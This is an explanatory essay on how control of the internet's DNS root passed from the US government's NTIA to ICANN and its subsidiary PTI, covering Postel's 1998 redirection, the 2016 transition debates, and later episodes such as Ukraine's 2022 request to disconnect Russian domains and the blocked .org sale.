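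On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed eight of the twelve root server operators and told them to copy the file from a machine at IANA instead. They complied, according to Domain Mondo's *The Day Jon Postel Freed Internet Root* (2015). Reports from the time differ. Tech Monitor counted five redirected servers, and another of its articles gave 23 January as the starting date. Tech Monitor also reported that Postel had told neither Network Solutions nor the government. Becky Burr of the Commerce Department said "We're very concerned" in an Associated Press report that *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) reproduced. After a telephone call with Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, Postel described the redirection as a test, and he ended it in February.

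Later accounts disagree about what Postel intended. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, argued that Postel wanted to put the root under IANA, where he thought it belonged. The message that started the redirection announced a "small step" in a transition and did not mention a test. Another message in the same discussion cites a taped interview in which Magaziner said Postel had suggested the word "test" to save face. A participant in a separate thread, *DNS root redirection test*, replied that Postel was rehearsing a contingency plan in case Network Solutions declared independence while holding the master file. The original message is better evidence of Postel's first intention than the explanations he gave after Washington objected. But moving the root to IANA would also have been a sensible contingency plan, so he may have had both aims.

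Bush (2002), a network engineer writing in the same discussion as Simon, thought the episode had convinced officials and large companies that "the engineers could not be trusted". Power over the root moved to the US government and to ICANN, in California.

In June 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy statement promising to let the private sector take over DNS management. ICANN was formed that autumn to do this. According to Wired, Postel was to be its chief technology officer but died around the time it was formed. A memorandum between ICANN and the department began the handover, and in 2000 a contract between ICANN and NTIA replaced the university's research contract for the IANA functions.

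The handover then remained incomplete for sixteen years. NTIA kept the IANA contract with ICANN and a separate cooperative agreement with Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions. ICANN and Verisign had no written agreement about managing the root, so NTIA linked the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Domain Names* concluded that these arrangements arguably gave the Department of Commerce more influence over ICANN than any other national government had.

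### One change to the root, before and after

Suppose the manager of .fr wanted to replace one of the domain's servers. The table follows the request through the system.

| Step | Until 30 September 2016 | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and check the request | ICANN's IANA department | PTI, with the same staff |
| Pass it on | To Verisign and NTIA | To Verisign |
| Authorise it | NTIA | No outside authorisation |
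| Edit, sign and distribute the root zone | Verisign, once NTIA has agreed | Verisign |

NTIA officials reviewed the paperwork to check that ICANN had met its obligations in recommending a change, but they did not decide who should run a top-level domain such as .fr. They approved requests through a web page and could refuse them. Changes to the contact details that IANA publishes for each top-level domain also needed their approval.

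In December 2014 NTIA published slides explaining its role (NTIA, 2014). Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, replied in a comment on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014) that the agency did not have to follow the steps it described. He said it could ignore ICANN and send Verisign its own instructions, and Congress or the president could make it do so. Auerbach believed NTIA had already overridden ICANN once, over the .us domain. He also noted that the root server operators had no legal duty to publish the resulting file and did so out of inertia and a wish to avoid inconsistency. Postel had relied on the same freedom in 1998, when he got the operators to change where they got the file by emailing them.

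The people who planned the transfer abolished the authorisation step without replacing it, because they judged that it did not contribute significantly to the security or stability of the DNS. But they still had to show that the software would work without it. Verisign and ICANN's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal Related to the IANA Functions Stewardship Transition* (2015) suggested running a duplicate of the system beside the real one for three months and comparing the results. The three months would start again if there was any unexplained difference.

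The parallel test ran from 6 April to 5 July 2016. ICANN entered each request in both systems, but only requests in the live system needed NTIA's approval. The two systems processed 208 requests and produced identical root zone files, according to Verisign and ICANN's *Final Report on Parallel Testing of Post-Transition Root Zone Management System* (2016).

The identical files also indicate that NTIA blocked none of the 208 requests, since a refusal would have left the real file without the change. That supports the planners' view that the step was a formality. However, a veto can make people more careful even if nobody uses it. ICANN's staff knew an outside agency would see their paperwork, and a three-month comparison of files could not measure that effect. The planners recommended a later study of whether the root needed new checks against mistakes or malicious changes by PTI or Verisign.

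### NTIA's part in signing the root

NTIA had a larger role in introducing DNSSEC at the root. In 2008 it wanted any signing plan to preserve the division of work between itself, ICANN and Verisign, and Verisign wrote its own proposal to follow that division (Verisign, 2008). In 2009 NTIA drafted the technical requirements with NIST (NTIA, 2009), and ICANN and Verisign then designed systems to meet them. The requirements set a target of signing the root by the end of 2009, but the three organisations agreed that a responsible introduction would take longer, according to NTIA (2010).

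They introduced the signatures gradually. In January 2010 the first root server began serving a signed zone with deliberately unusable keys, so nobody could validate the signatures. This let engineers see whether the longer answers caused trouble before anyone depended on the signatures. All the root servers were serving this version by early May. On 9 June NTIA published the test results in its *Availability of Testing and Evaluation Report and Intent To Proceed* (2010). ICANN held the first key ceremony in Culpeper a week later and the second in El Segundo on 12 July, according to IANA's *Launch Status Updates*. It published the trust anchor on 15 July. Verisign credited the successful tests with persuading the Commerce Department to authorise the signing.

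For six years after the department's initial approval, NTIA also had to authorise each signed key response, the file of signatures that a ceremony produced for Verisign. A US official could therefore prevent Verisign from using the file even if the ceremony had gone perfectly. Under the 2015 proposal, ICANN itself would authenticate the file after the transfer. This removed the only organisation outside ICANN and Verisign with formal power to reject a ceremony's output.

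### The conditions NTIA set

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand its role to "the global multistakeholder community". In internet governance, "multistakeholder" describes decisions that companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments make together. The agency asked ICANN to convene these groups and produce a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to satisfy four principles:

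- strengthen multistakeholder decision-making;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
- give IANA's customers and partners around the world the service they need and expect;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would reject any plan that gave its role to a government-led or intergovernmental organisation, citing bipartisan resolutions that both houses of Congress had passed. This ruled out a treaty body or a United Nations agency. NTIA would also judge whether a plan met the conditions.

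NTIA (2014) called its agreement with Verisign "inextricably intertwined" with the IANA contract and said it would coordinate a parallel transition. The IANA contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, but the planning took longer, so NTIA extended the contract by a year.

### Who wrote the plan

In July 2014 a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities took charge of planning the transition. It asked each of the three communities that use IANA's services to write its own plan, since they already made policy for their own parts of the system.

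| Community | What IANA does for it | Who drafted its plan | Submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Supplies blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries | A team from the registries' regions | January 2015 |
| Protocol parameters | Keeps lists of the codes that internet protocols use | A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | January 2015 |
| Names | Manages the root zone | A working group with 152 members and participants | June 2015 |

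The first two had a fairly easy task. The regional registries are independent organisations, so they could replace NTIA as ICANN's customer and sign their own contract. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, already had an agreement with ICANN and was happy with it. Its plan, included in *IANA ICG Response* (2016), left the daily work unchanged.

The names community had no separate organisation that could sign a contract with ICANN, because it met mainly through ICANN's own councils and committees. In December 2014 the community's working group proposed an independent company, "Contract Co.", to take over NTIA's contract. Public comments showed that parts of this idea would not win consensus.

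The group then compared seven models with help from outside lawyers. It rejected two that used legal trusts, because the law in some other countries might not recognise trusts. The final choice was between keeping IANA as a separate department within ICANN and making it a separate company under ICANN's control. The group chose the company because ICANN could sign a contract with it, and because a company would be easier to separate from ICANN later. Reaching agreement took more than 100 calls and meetings and 4,000 emails.

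This choice meant that ICANN would supervise its own subsidiary, whereas NTIA had been independent of ICANN. Somebody therefore had to be able to overrule ICANN. A second body, the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability, wrote the terms for doing so. The names plan explicitly depended on those terms and would have to be revised if any of the required powers were missing.

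The coordination group published the combined plan for comment in July 2015, before the accountability terms were ready. Many people complained that this made the names plan hard to judge. Of 157 comments, 65% supported the plan fully or with qualifications, 11% opposed it and 9% opposed any transfer. The comments came only from people who followed the subject closely enough to write in. About 28% came from North America and 3% from Latin America and the Caribbean.

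In March 2016, once the accountability terms were complete, the IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group unanimously approved the final version of its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2016) and sent it to NTIA through ICANN's Board. NTIA accepted the plan and, despite a last-minute lawsuit, let the contract expire on 30 September.

### What replaced NTIA's powers

| What NTIA did | Who does it now |
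|---|---|
| Authorised root zone changes and signed keys | Nobody outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign |
| Approved major changes to the root's design, such as the introduction of DNSSEC | ICANN's Board, on a standing committee's recommendation |
| Approved IANA's reports and external communications | Nobody |
| Monitored IANA's performance | A customer committee and periodic review teams |
| Could choose a new operator for the naming functions | ICANN, after several community votes |

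The new subsidiary, which the planners called Post-Transition IANA, became Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) sets out PTI's duties in managing the root zone. PTI also does the IANA work for the numbers and protocol communities as ICANN's subcontractor.

ICANN is PTI's only member, funds it and appoints its board. The plan allowed employees of ICANN or PTI to hold three of the board's five seats. This makes it hard to accept the coordination group's argument that a separate subsidiary would ensure that ICANN could oversee the work independently. The legal separation makes it easier to remove PTI from ICANN, but it does little to make either independent of the other while they remain together.

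The standing committee on the root's design includes more outsiders. The plan gave seats to ICANN's Board, PTI and Verisign, but also to the IETF, the regional address registries, domain registries and ICANN's advisory committees on security and the root servers. The committee can call for public comment if a change might put the root at risk, but ICANN's Board makes the final decision.

PTI's direct customers monitor its daily work through the Customer Standing Committee. Companies that run generic domains such as .com appoint two members, managers of country domains appoint two more, and PTI appoints a liaison. Governments and other groups may also send liaisons. The committee compares PTI's performance with the targets in its contract and asks PTI to correct any faults. The names working group had considered NTIA's targets inadequate for such an important service, so it set a stricter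 requirement that PTI measure and publish how long each stage of a root zone request takes.

A separate review team examines PTI's record and its statement of work more broadly. The bylaws required the first review to begin by October 2018 and allowed no more than five years between reviews. Neither the team nor the customer committee may reopen policy questions, such as who should qualify for a new top-level domain.

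### Replacing PTI

The customer committee cannot dismiss PTI. The plan for doing so outside the regular reviews has six stages:

1. The committee finds a fault, and its own procedure fails to get PTI to correct it.
2. A further procedure for persistent problems also fails.
3. The councils for country domains and generic domains each vote by a supermajority to call a special review.
4. If the reviewers recommend considering separation, both councils must approve by a supermajority. ICANN's Board and the wider community must approve as well.
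5. A new working group studies the options. It may recommend doing nothing, inviting bids from other operators, or reorganising PTI or separating it from ICANN.
6. The Board and the community must approve any new operator.

PTI had 18 months after the transfer to write a detailed plan for handing over to a successor, and it must review the plan every year. ICANN has to pay for the handover and may not raise domain operators' fees to cover it.

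NTIA could have replaced ICANN by awarding the next contract to somebody else. Replacing the operator now takes much longer, and ICANN's Board votes twice on whether its own subsidiary should lose the work. The process is slow because a hasty change of operator could disrupt the root, but this makes the threat of replacement useful only against a long-running failure. The threat would not stop a single improper change to .fr, which Verisign could publish the same day.

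The IETF and the regional registries can leave more easily than the names community. The IETF may cancel its agreement with six months' notice, and the registries may terminate theirs under its terms, with arbitration if the parties disagree. Both groups existed outside ICANN before the transfer, which gave them a stronger position.

### The Empowered Community

If ICANN's Board refuses to act on a review, the names community can appeal to the Empowered Community, a body that the accountability group designed to enforce decisions against the Board. It is a nonprofit association under Californian law, and five groups from within ICANN take part in it:

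- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional address registries;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual internet users;
- the Governmental Advisory Committee.

The association has a legal form because ICANN's councils and committees are parts of ICANN and might otherwise lack standing to sue it. At a public forum (ICANN, 2026), Alejandra Reynoso, who represents the country domains, described the association as a way for these groups to enforce their powers legally.

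The Empowered Community formally appoints ICANN's directors and can remove individual directors or the whole Board. It can reject ICANN's budget, PTI's budget and the Board's decisions about IANA reviews. It can also inspect records and start investigations, as BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* notes. The Board cannot amend the "Fundamental Bylaws", which protect these powers, without the Community's consent.

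The accountability group considered making the community ICANN's sole member, which would have given it wider rights under California law. The final design instead made the community the "sole designator" of directors, with a specific list of powers. Directors owe their duties to ICANN and do not have to follow instructions from whoever nominated them.

An individual who wants to challenge a Board decision must persuade one of the five groups to adopt the petition. At least one other group must support it before the community holds a forum and a final vote. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* stresses that the five representatives who run the association may only pass on their groups' decisions.

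Recalling the whole Board or rejecting a budget normally takes the support of four of the five groups, and amending a Fundamental Bylaw takes three. Two objections defeat any of these proposals. As with the thresholds in the key ceremonies, groups can also block a proposal by staying silent. Two silent groups are enough under the four-of-five rule, and three under the three-of-five rule. The high threshold protects ICANN from a small faction, but it also protects a bad Board if two groups are content with it. Governments are one of the five groups and cannot carry any of these votes alone, which is consistent with NTIA's refusal to accept a government-led successor.

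In 2026 the community used its approval power on an uncontroversial proposal. The Board wanted to lengthen the interval between reviews of the customer committee's effectiveness from three years to five. It also wanted the five years between IANA reviews to run from the end of the previous review instead of from the date that review's team first convened. Jeffrey (2026) asked for the community's consent on 11 May in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments*, and voting closed on 2 July. Four of the five groups approved, all but the government committee, according to *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (Valdez, Zuck and colleagues, 2026). The procedure took less than two months, but both changes make oversight less frequent and the Board had proposed them, so the vote is weak evidence of how the community would handle a fight with the Board.

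People can also take a complaint to independent review, in which a panel of outside arbitrators decides whether ICANN has broken its articles or bylaws. The plan let PTI's customers use this review once they had tried the ordinary complaints procedures. It excluded disputes over who should run a country's domain, which are among the most sensitive decisions IANA makes, and left the managers of those domains to design an appeals process later.

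### Verisign's new contract

Without NTIA in its oversight role, ICANN and Verisign needed a direct agreement with each other. They had negotiated the technical proposal in confidence, at Verisign's request, but the coordination group insisted on public review of the contract. ICANN posted the draft for 30 days from 29 June 2016, its Board approved the terms on 9 August, and both parties signed on 28 September, two days before the IANA contract expired.

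The contract runs for eight years and pays Verisign a nominal fee to edit, sign and distribute the root zone. According to ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016), the community can require ICANN to transfer the work to another company, but only after three years and through a consensus process. The agreement also introduced monthly performance reports, starting with Verisign's *Root Zone Maintainer's Monthly Service Level Report* (2016) for October.

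ICANN and Verisign renewed the Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement in October 2024 for eight more years. CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* dates Verisign's service to 1993, counting the years when Network Solutions did the work. The 2016 transfer moved Verisign from an agreement with the United States government to one with ICANN, but did not open the work to competition.

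### What stayed in the United States

ICANN remained a California nonprofit. PTI and the Empowered Community are also Californian, so the community would rely on US law to enforce its powers against the Board. ICANN still had to ask the US Treasury for a licence if serving a domain might violate US sanctions. Verisign, a US company, continued to edit the root zone and hold the ZSK, and kept its cooperative agreement with NTIA for other purposes. The KSK stayed in Culpeper and El Segundo.

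Some commenters on the plan objected that the United States was giving up jurisdiction over the root, while others objected that it was keeping that jurisdiction. The names working group found that it would need a long and detailed analysis to work out what moving ICANN to another country would achieve. The coordination group thought that moving ICANN at the same time as the transfer would add complexity and risk, and left the question to a second phase of the accountability work.

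## The arguments over the transfer and what has happened since

On 14 September 2016, sixteen days before the IANA contract expired, a Senate subcommittee questioned nine witnesses about whether the government should let it expire. The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, wanted to stop the transfer. Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, wanted to complete it on time. Some other witnesses wanted the government to move more slowly or give up only part of its role. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), contains specific predictions from both sides, and several of them can now be checked against ten years of events.

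### The case against the transfer

Cruz first argued from the First Amendment, which restrains American governments but not companies or foreign states. He said that while the US government had authority over the root, it had a duty to ensure that no website lost its place on the internet because of its ideas, a duty ICANN does not have. He gave Strickling a hypothetical in which ICANN removed a website for its politics, and said he assumed NTIA would step in.

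Strickling replied, correctly, that NTIA had no role in such matters. The root zone lists .com and .fr but not the names beneath them, so the IANA contract had nothing to do with individual websites. A censor at the root could cut off all of .fr but could not single out one French newspaper. ICANN has some influence over individual names through its contracts with the companies that sell them, but NTIA had no part in enforcing those contracts, so the transfer could not remove any protection for individual websites.

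Cruz also feared that China, Russia and Iran would gain influence. He quoted Fadi Chehadé, who had recently left as ICANN's chief executive, as saying that ICANN would lose part of its global legitimacy if it did not engage with China. Chehadé had since become co-chair of an advisory committee for an internet conference that China organised. Strickling agreed that the United States would have the same standing as Russia or Iran on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee. But the Board would have to give the committee's advice special weight only if no government objected to it, so the United States could deny that weight to any advice it disliked.

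Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official who had spent two years working on the plan within ICANN, made this objection more precise. The plan would raise the vote the Board needed to reject governments' advice from a simple majority to 60% of directors. It would also let governments take a voting seat in the Empowered Community, which would be able to remove directors. He concluded that every government except the American one would gain power.

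Steve DelBianco, who had represented businesses in the planning, answered that the new bylaws also limited governments' power. Until then, only the committee's own rules had required its advice to be unanimous, and a majority of governments could have dropped that requirement. The bylaws now required unanimity before the Board had to defer. Governments would also have no vote when the community challenged a decision that followed their advice. On paper, governments gained influence when they all agreed, but a hostile majority lost its best route to influence.

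Several witnesses worried that the government would lose its leverage over ICANN. Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that the government should stop approving changes to the root zone. But he didn't want it to give up the contract at the same time, because the contract let NTIA threaten to offer the work to another operator, as it had nearly done in 2012. He wanted to keep some kind of contract for a trial period. Rosenzweig also wanted a trial. He said the planners had tested the software for three months, but nobody had tested the new system for holding ICANN to account.

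Other critics distrusted ICANN because of its past behavior. Senator Charles Grassley cited a review panel's July finding of "cavalier treatment" of requests. Dawn Grove, a lawyer for the parent company of the golf brand Ping, said the company had paid $1.5 million at auction to keep .ping from an applicant that had never made or sold a Ping product. John Horton, whose company tracks online pharmacies, said ICANN dismissed complaints about lawless domain sellers and kept its reasons secret. DelBianco replied that NTIA had no power under the contract to help Grove or Horton. That answered the argument for keeping the contract, but their experience was still a reason to doubt that ICANN had earned more independence.

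### The case for the transfer

Strickling argued that if the United States broke its promise to make the transfer, Russia and China would find it easier to win support from other governments. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, a majority of governments had wanted to give more authority over the internet to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Some had used the IANA contract as an excuse, saying that if the United States had a role, they should have one too. American diplomats had since won over about 30 governments, and dozens more were undecided. Strickling accepted that the transfer would not change Russian or Chinese views, but both countries needed other countries' votes.

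Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, stressed that the system was voluntary. Network operators use ICANN's root because everyone else does, and if they lost confidence in it they could switch to another. He warned that keeping the contract might lead to a second ICANN outside the United States, which would have no obligation to protect .gov or .mil.

Jonathan Zuck, who led a trade association for app developers, cited Gopher, once a popular way of finding things on the internet, as a precedent. In 1993 the University of Minnesota began charging for it, which hastened the move to the World Wide Web. The comparison is imperfect because people could switch to the Web one at a time and still use Gopher, while a second root is useful only if a great many operators adopt it together.

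DelBianco argued that a delay would endanger the new checks on ICANN. The Board had accepted them only because the transfer depended on them, and they would take effect on the day of the transfer. If Congress postponed it, everyone who disliked part of the compromise would try to reopen it. He also thought a trial would prove nothing, because the community's strongest powers, such as removing the whole Board, were for emergencies that might not occur for years. He had tested the plan against 37 imaginary crises, but Rosenzweig thought even a minute of real experience was worth more than any number of these tests.

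The two sides disagreed most deeply about whether the IANA contract gave the government any leverage over ICANN's wider behaviour. Strickling said it did not, because it covered only technical work. Rosenzweig said that ICANN behaved better because it knew it could lose the contract. Both views had some merit. Zuck, who had pressed ICANN for reform for eleven years, said the offer to end the contract had produced a proper system of accountability, which the contract itself had never done. NTIA got the most from its leverage by agreeing to give up the contract, and it could do that only once.

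### Objections from abroad

Many critics outside the United States had the opposite complaint, that the transfer left ICANN subject to American courts, lawmakers and sanctions. In February 2014 Chehadé told the French Senate about work on a parallel international structure for ICANN, perhaps in Switzerland. According to Rosenzweig, a French Senate report that July proposed a "world ICANN" with a legal status like that of the Red Cross. Brazil's government dissented in 2017 from the accountability group's recommendations on jurisdiction because they left American authorities able to interfere with ICANN's global work.

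In the hearing, senators treated any such move as a danger. Marby would not guarantee that ICANN would stay in California forever, but he said it would be easier to start a new organisation elsewhere than to move the existing one. DelBianco added that the bylaws and articles of incorporation specified California, and that the Board could not change them without the community's consent. These assurances confirmed the tie to California that the foreign critics disliked.

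### Did the government own the root zone?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property. If the root zone belonged to the government, NTIA could not give it away without a law allowing it. In September 2015 Cruz, Grassley and two Republican congressmen asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the question. According to the Washington Times (2015), they reasoned that the Defense Department had paid for much of the research behind the root zone file. GAO's 2000 opinion on a similar question, *Department of Commerce*, found it uncertain whether a transfer would include government property and unclear whether the Commerce Department could legally hand any over.

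GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2016), issued two days before the hearing, was more definite. It concluded that the government was unlikely to own either the root zone file or the domain name system as a whole. The auditors found no government copyright or patent in either. Owners can also normally exclude others from their property, but nobody seemed to have an exclusive right to possess or use the root zone, which is public.

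The government did own some related things, such as the trademark "InterNIC" and paper copies of reports, but it would keep them. It also had a right to ICANN's and Verisign's work for as long as their agreements lasted. Ending an agreement early would dispose of that right, which the auditors found NTIA had the authority to do, but letting the agreement expire would not dispose of any property.

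GAO heavily qualified its opinion, noting that no court had decided the question and that important contracts from the 1970s to the 1990s were missing. In *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on GAO Report*, Strickling (2016) welcomed the finding that NTIA was not transferring any property that required approval from Congress, but did not mention these doubts.

Szóka thought the auditors had missed the best argument, which was that the government had always been able to decide who maintained the copy of the file that everyone used, even if it did not own the information in it. He asked whether, if NTIA had given the IANA work to another operator in 2012, ICANN could simply have kept it. Becky Burr, who had led the government's work on the original 1998 policy, replied that this control was limited and temporary. It came from an agreement in which Network Solutions promised not to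 change the root without the government's approval. Her account fits GAO's view that the government did not own the file but had rights under contracts that would expire, though it does not show that Szóka was wrong about the value of those rights.

### A ban on spending

Congress had also tried to stop the transfer through the budget. A provision in the spending law for fiscal year 2016 barred NTIA from using the money to "relinquish" its responsibility for domain name functions. Such provisions, called riders, had been in force since fiscal year 2015. The latest one expired on 30 September 2016, the same day as the IANA contract.

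Cruz accused NTIA of breaking the law because it had paid about $30,000 for outside experts and meetings to assess the plan, as well as the salaries of staff who worked on it. He warned NTIA's employees that they might be committing a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Strickling answered that preparing to give up a responsibility was not the same as giving it up. He added that a congressional committee had told NTIA to review any plan thoroughly, which required spending money. Cruz replied that a committee's instructions could not override a statute, and that the instructions accompanied a bill that had never become law.

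Even under Strickling's reading, the ban postponed the transfer, because NTIA had to keep its role while the rider was in force. Cruz said this reading made the ban meaningless, since NTIA could do everything except take the last step. Szóka argued more persuasively that NTIA had already decided not to renew the contract, and that officials had made this decision on paid time.

The dispute mattered only if Congress passed another law. Strickling promised to renew the contract if a new law required it, and said NTIA was ready to do so as late as the night of 30 September. Cruz and his allies tried to add a new ban to that month's funding bill but failed.

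### Four states go to court

On 28 September the Republican attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued NTIA in a federal court in Galveston, Texas. They claimed that the transfer would violate the Constitution's property clause, the First Amendment and the law on how agencies make decisions, according to ICANN's *State of Arizona vs NTIA*. Courthouse News reported that they also claimed ICANN "could simply shut down '.gov'" and with it the states' own websites. They asked Judge George Hanks to stop the transfer while the case continued.

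An unusually broad group opposed the states in the Internet Society's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016). The signatories included trade associations for internet companies, the browser developer Mozilla, the civil liberties group Access Now and several engineers. They told the judge that the states had severely misunderstood both the IANA functions and the transfer.

Hanks refused the request on 30 September, and the contract expired that night. To win, the states had to satisfy four conditions, and Murphy (2016), in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*, quotes the judge's finding that they had met none of them. They had not shown that:

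- they were likely to win at trial;
- they faced a serious threat of irreparable harm;
- this harm would outweigh the harm to the United States from stopping the transfer;
- an order would be consistent with the public interest.

The states had offered only their lawyers' statements and hearsay about what ICANN "might" or "could" do. Hanks also pointed out, in a passage that Domain Name Wire reproduces, that any harm in their examples of ICANN's past misconduct had occurred under the same government oversight they wanted to preserve.

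This last point was the judge's best, and it applies equally to Grove's and Horton's complaints in the Senate. But the judge ruled only on whether to halt the transfer at the last minute. According to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016), the states dropped their case on 14 October, so the court never made a final decision on who had owned the root zone.

### Creditors try to seize Iran's domain

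During the debate in Congress over whether ICANN would obey foreign governments, an American court was deciding whether ICANN could be made to take away a foreign government's domain. In 2002 a federal court had found Iran liable for its role in a 1996 bombing in Jerusalem, according to Lawfare. The family of Ira Weinstein, one of the victims, could not collect the damages, and neither could other victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea. In 2014 they served legal papers on ICANN, claiming the domains .ir, .sy and .kp as property that could go towards the debts.

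A district court threw out the creditors' claims. They appealed, and the Justice Department took ICANN's side. Henderson (2016), writing for the appeals court on 2 August, upheld the decision. The law allowed the court to protect people who had no part in the original wrong, and the creditors could not take the domains without hurting ICANN and many others. A summary of the D.C. Circuit's *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) refers to the "enormous third-party interests at stake".

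The court considered the risk of a split in the root. If an American judge could reassign .ir to pay a debt, operators elsewhere might stop trusting ICANN's root zone and adopt another. The Internet Commerce Association's *Court of Appeals Avoids “Doomsday Effect” in Iran ccTLD Decision* reproduces the passage, which quotes the Justice Department's observation that no technical obstacle would prevent operators from doing so. The court did not need to decide whether a split would be as catastrophic as some people feared, because ICANN had an interest in avoiding one either way.

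The court also left open whether a country owns its domain. The creditors' position weakened in 2018, when the Supreme Court ruled in another case against Iran that the provision they had relied on does not by itself remove a foreign state's immunity. But a differently drafted law, or another kind of claim, could raise the question again.

This case came two months before the transfer, so it is not direct evidence of the transfer's effects. It is better evidence on the objection from abroad. American judges decided the fate of Iran's domain. Iran could welcome the result, but the judges reached it by weighing the consequences, not because they lacked power over the domain. At that time NTIA would also have had to authorise any reassignment, and the Justice Department's position suggests that NTIA would have been reluctant. Since October 2016, ICANN could carry out a court order to reassign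 a domain without the executive branch's agreement.

### Ukraine asks ICANN to disconnect Russia

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, wrote to Marby asking for "strict sanctions" in the domain name system. He wanted ICANN to:

- revoke .ru, .рф (the Cyrillic domain for Russia) and .su (the old Soviet domain), permanently or temporarily;
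- help to revoke the certificates that browsers use to authenticate sites under those domains;
- shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda sites had helped make the war possible, and that people would find more reliable information without them. He separately asked RIPE NCC, the regional address registry that serves Russia, to take back its Russian members' internet addresses.

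Marby refused on 2 March. His letter, quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, said that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its work on country domains was mostly checking requests from authorised people in those countries. He wrote that if ICANN began acting on one country's requests about another, the effects on trust would be "devastating and permanent". The next day, Olive (2022) added in a note to community leaders, *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, that running a country's domain day to day was a local responsibility.

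Other internet organisations took the same view. RIPE NCC (2022) told Ukraine that there was a strong consensus for a neutral DNS. Andrew Sullivan, the Internet Society's chief executive, wrote that disconnecting another country from the internet was as wrong as a government disconnecting its own.

ICANN did not have the power to do everything Fedorov wanted. For example, other organisations issue the certificates. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list, which North American network operators use, thought ICANN could have shut down its own root servers in Russia. But other operators had many more there, and closing every root server in the country would have slowed Russian lookups only slightly unless Russia also blocked access to root servers abroad.

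Removing .ru from the root zone would have been much more serious, because people around the world would have lost access to names ending in .ru as their resolvers' stored answers expired. Marby wrote that ICANN's policies did not allow this, but PTI and Verisign could have made the change without anyone else's consent. Russia's operator would also have struggled to appeal within ICANN, because the planners of the transfer had excluded disputes over country domains from independent review.

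ICANN had strong reasons of its own to refuse to remove .ru. Russia had passed a law in 2019 that provided for a national domain name system, and removing .ru would have given it a strong reason to use one. Other governments would have wondered whether their domains might be removed next. The possibility of a split root, which Marby had described to the senators in 2016, protected Russia's domain better than anything in ICANN's bylaws.

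The transfer probably made ICANN's refusal to remove .ru more convincing. Under the system in place six years earlier, the removal would have needed approval from the US government, which was imposing sanctions on Russia. It might well have said no, since in April 2022 the US Treasury exempted many internet services, including domain registration, from those sanctions. But Russia could have presented either answer as Washington's. This supports Strickling's view that American oversight made it harder for ICANN to appear neutral.

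### The sale of .org

The Internet Society controls the Public Interest Registry, a non-profit that runs .org. In November 2019 it announced that it would sell the registry for $1.135 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Chehadé, whose conduct had troubled Cruz, was advising Ethos. Many charities use .org, and they feared that an owner with investors to repay would raise prices or give in to governments that wanted to silence them. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, despite objections from nearly everyone who commented.

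The registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Board put off its decision while it asked for more information. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises charitable organisations in the state, demanded documents from ICANN. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale. He criticised the secrecy around Ethos and the large debt the registry would take on, and said his office would do whatever was necessary to protect Californians and non-profit organisations.

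The Board withheld its consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit owner with one that answered to investors, and to the registry taking on $360 million of debt to help pay for its own purchase. Charities, members of Congress and many internet users had also opposed the sale for months, so it's impossible to say whether Becerra's letter changed the outcome. But unlike the other opponents, Becerra had legal authority over ICANN.

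This result is mixed evidence for the arguments of 2016. Critics who thought ICANN was too close to the domain industry had reason to feel vindicated by the removal of the price limits. Marby had reassured the senators that ICANN would remain subject to California law, and in this case that law had an effect. The Empowered Community had no power to approve or reject the sale. It could have threatened to remove directors, but that would have been a slow and drastic way to influence a single contract.

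The affair also complicates the case for giving ICANN immunity from American law. Immunity might protect Iran's domain from creditors and Russia's from sanctions, but it would also have prevented Becerra from intervening on behalf of charities worldwide. Critics who want ICANN out of California therefore need to explain who would take over the state attorney general's oversight role.

In December 2022, an independent review panel in ICANN's own appeals system ruled on a complaint from Namecheap, a company that sells domain names. The panel found that ICANN had broken its commitment to transparency when it removed the price limits. The ruling came more than three years after ICANN's decision and did not restore the limits.

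### Sanctions

ICANN's need for Treasury licences can affect even routine services, such as changing a domain's servers. The second phase of the accountability work, which finished in 2018, recommended that ICANN seek a general licence so that it would not have to apply case by case.

A general licence would save time and reduce the risk that an official's delay leaves a country's domain out of date. It would not solve the problem Brazil raised, because the Treasury can withdraw a licence. The exemption of April 2022 had the same limitation. The United States left Russia's domains alone, but it could have decided otherwise.

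### The record to 2026

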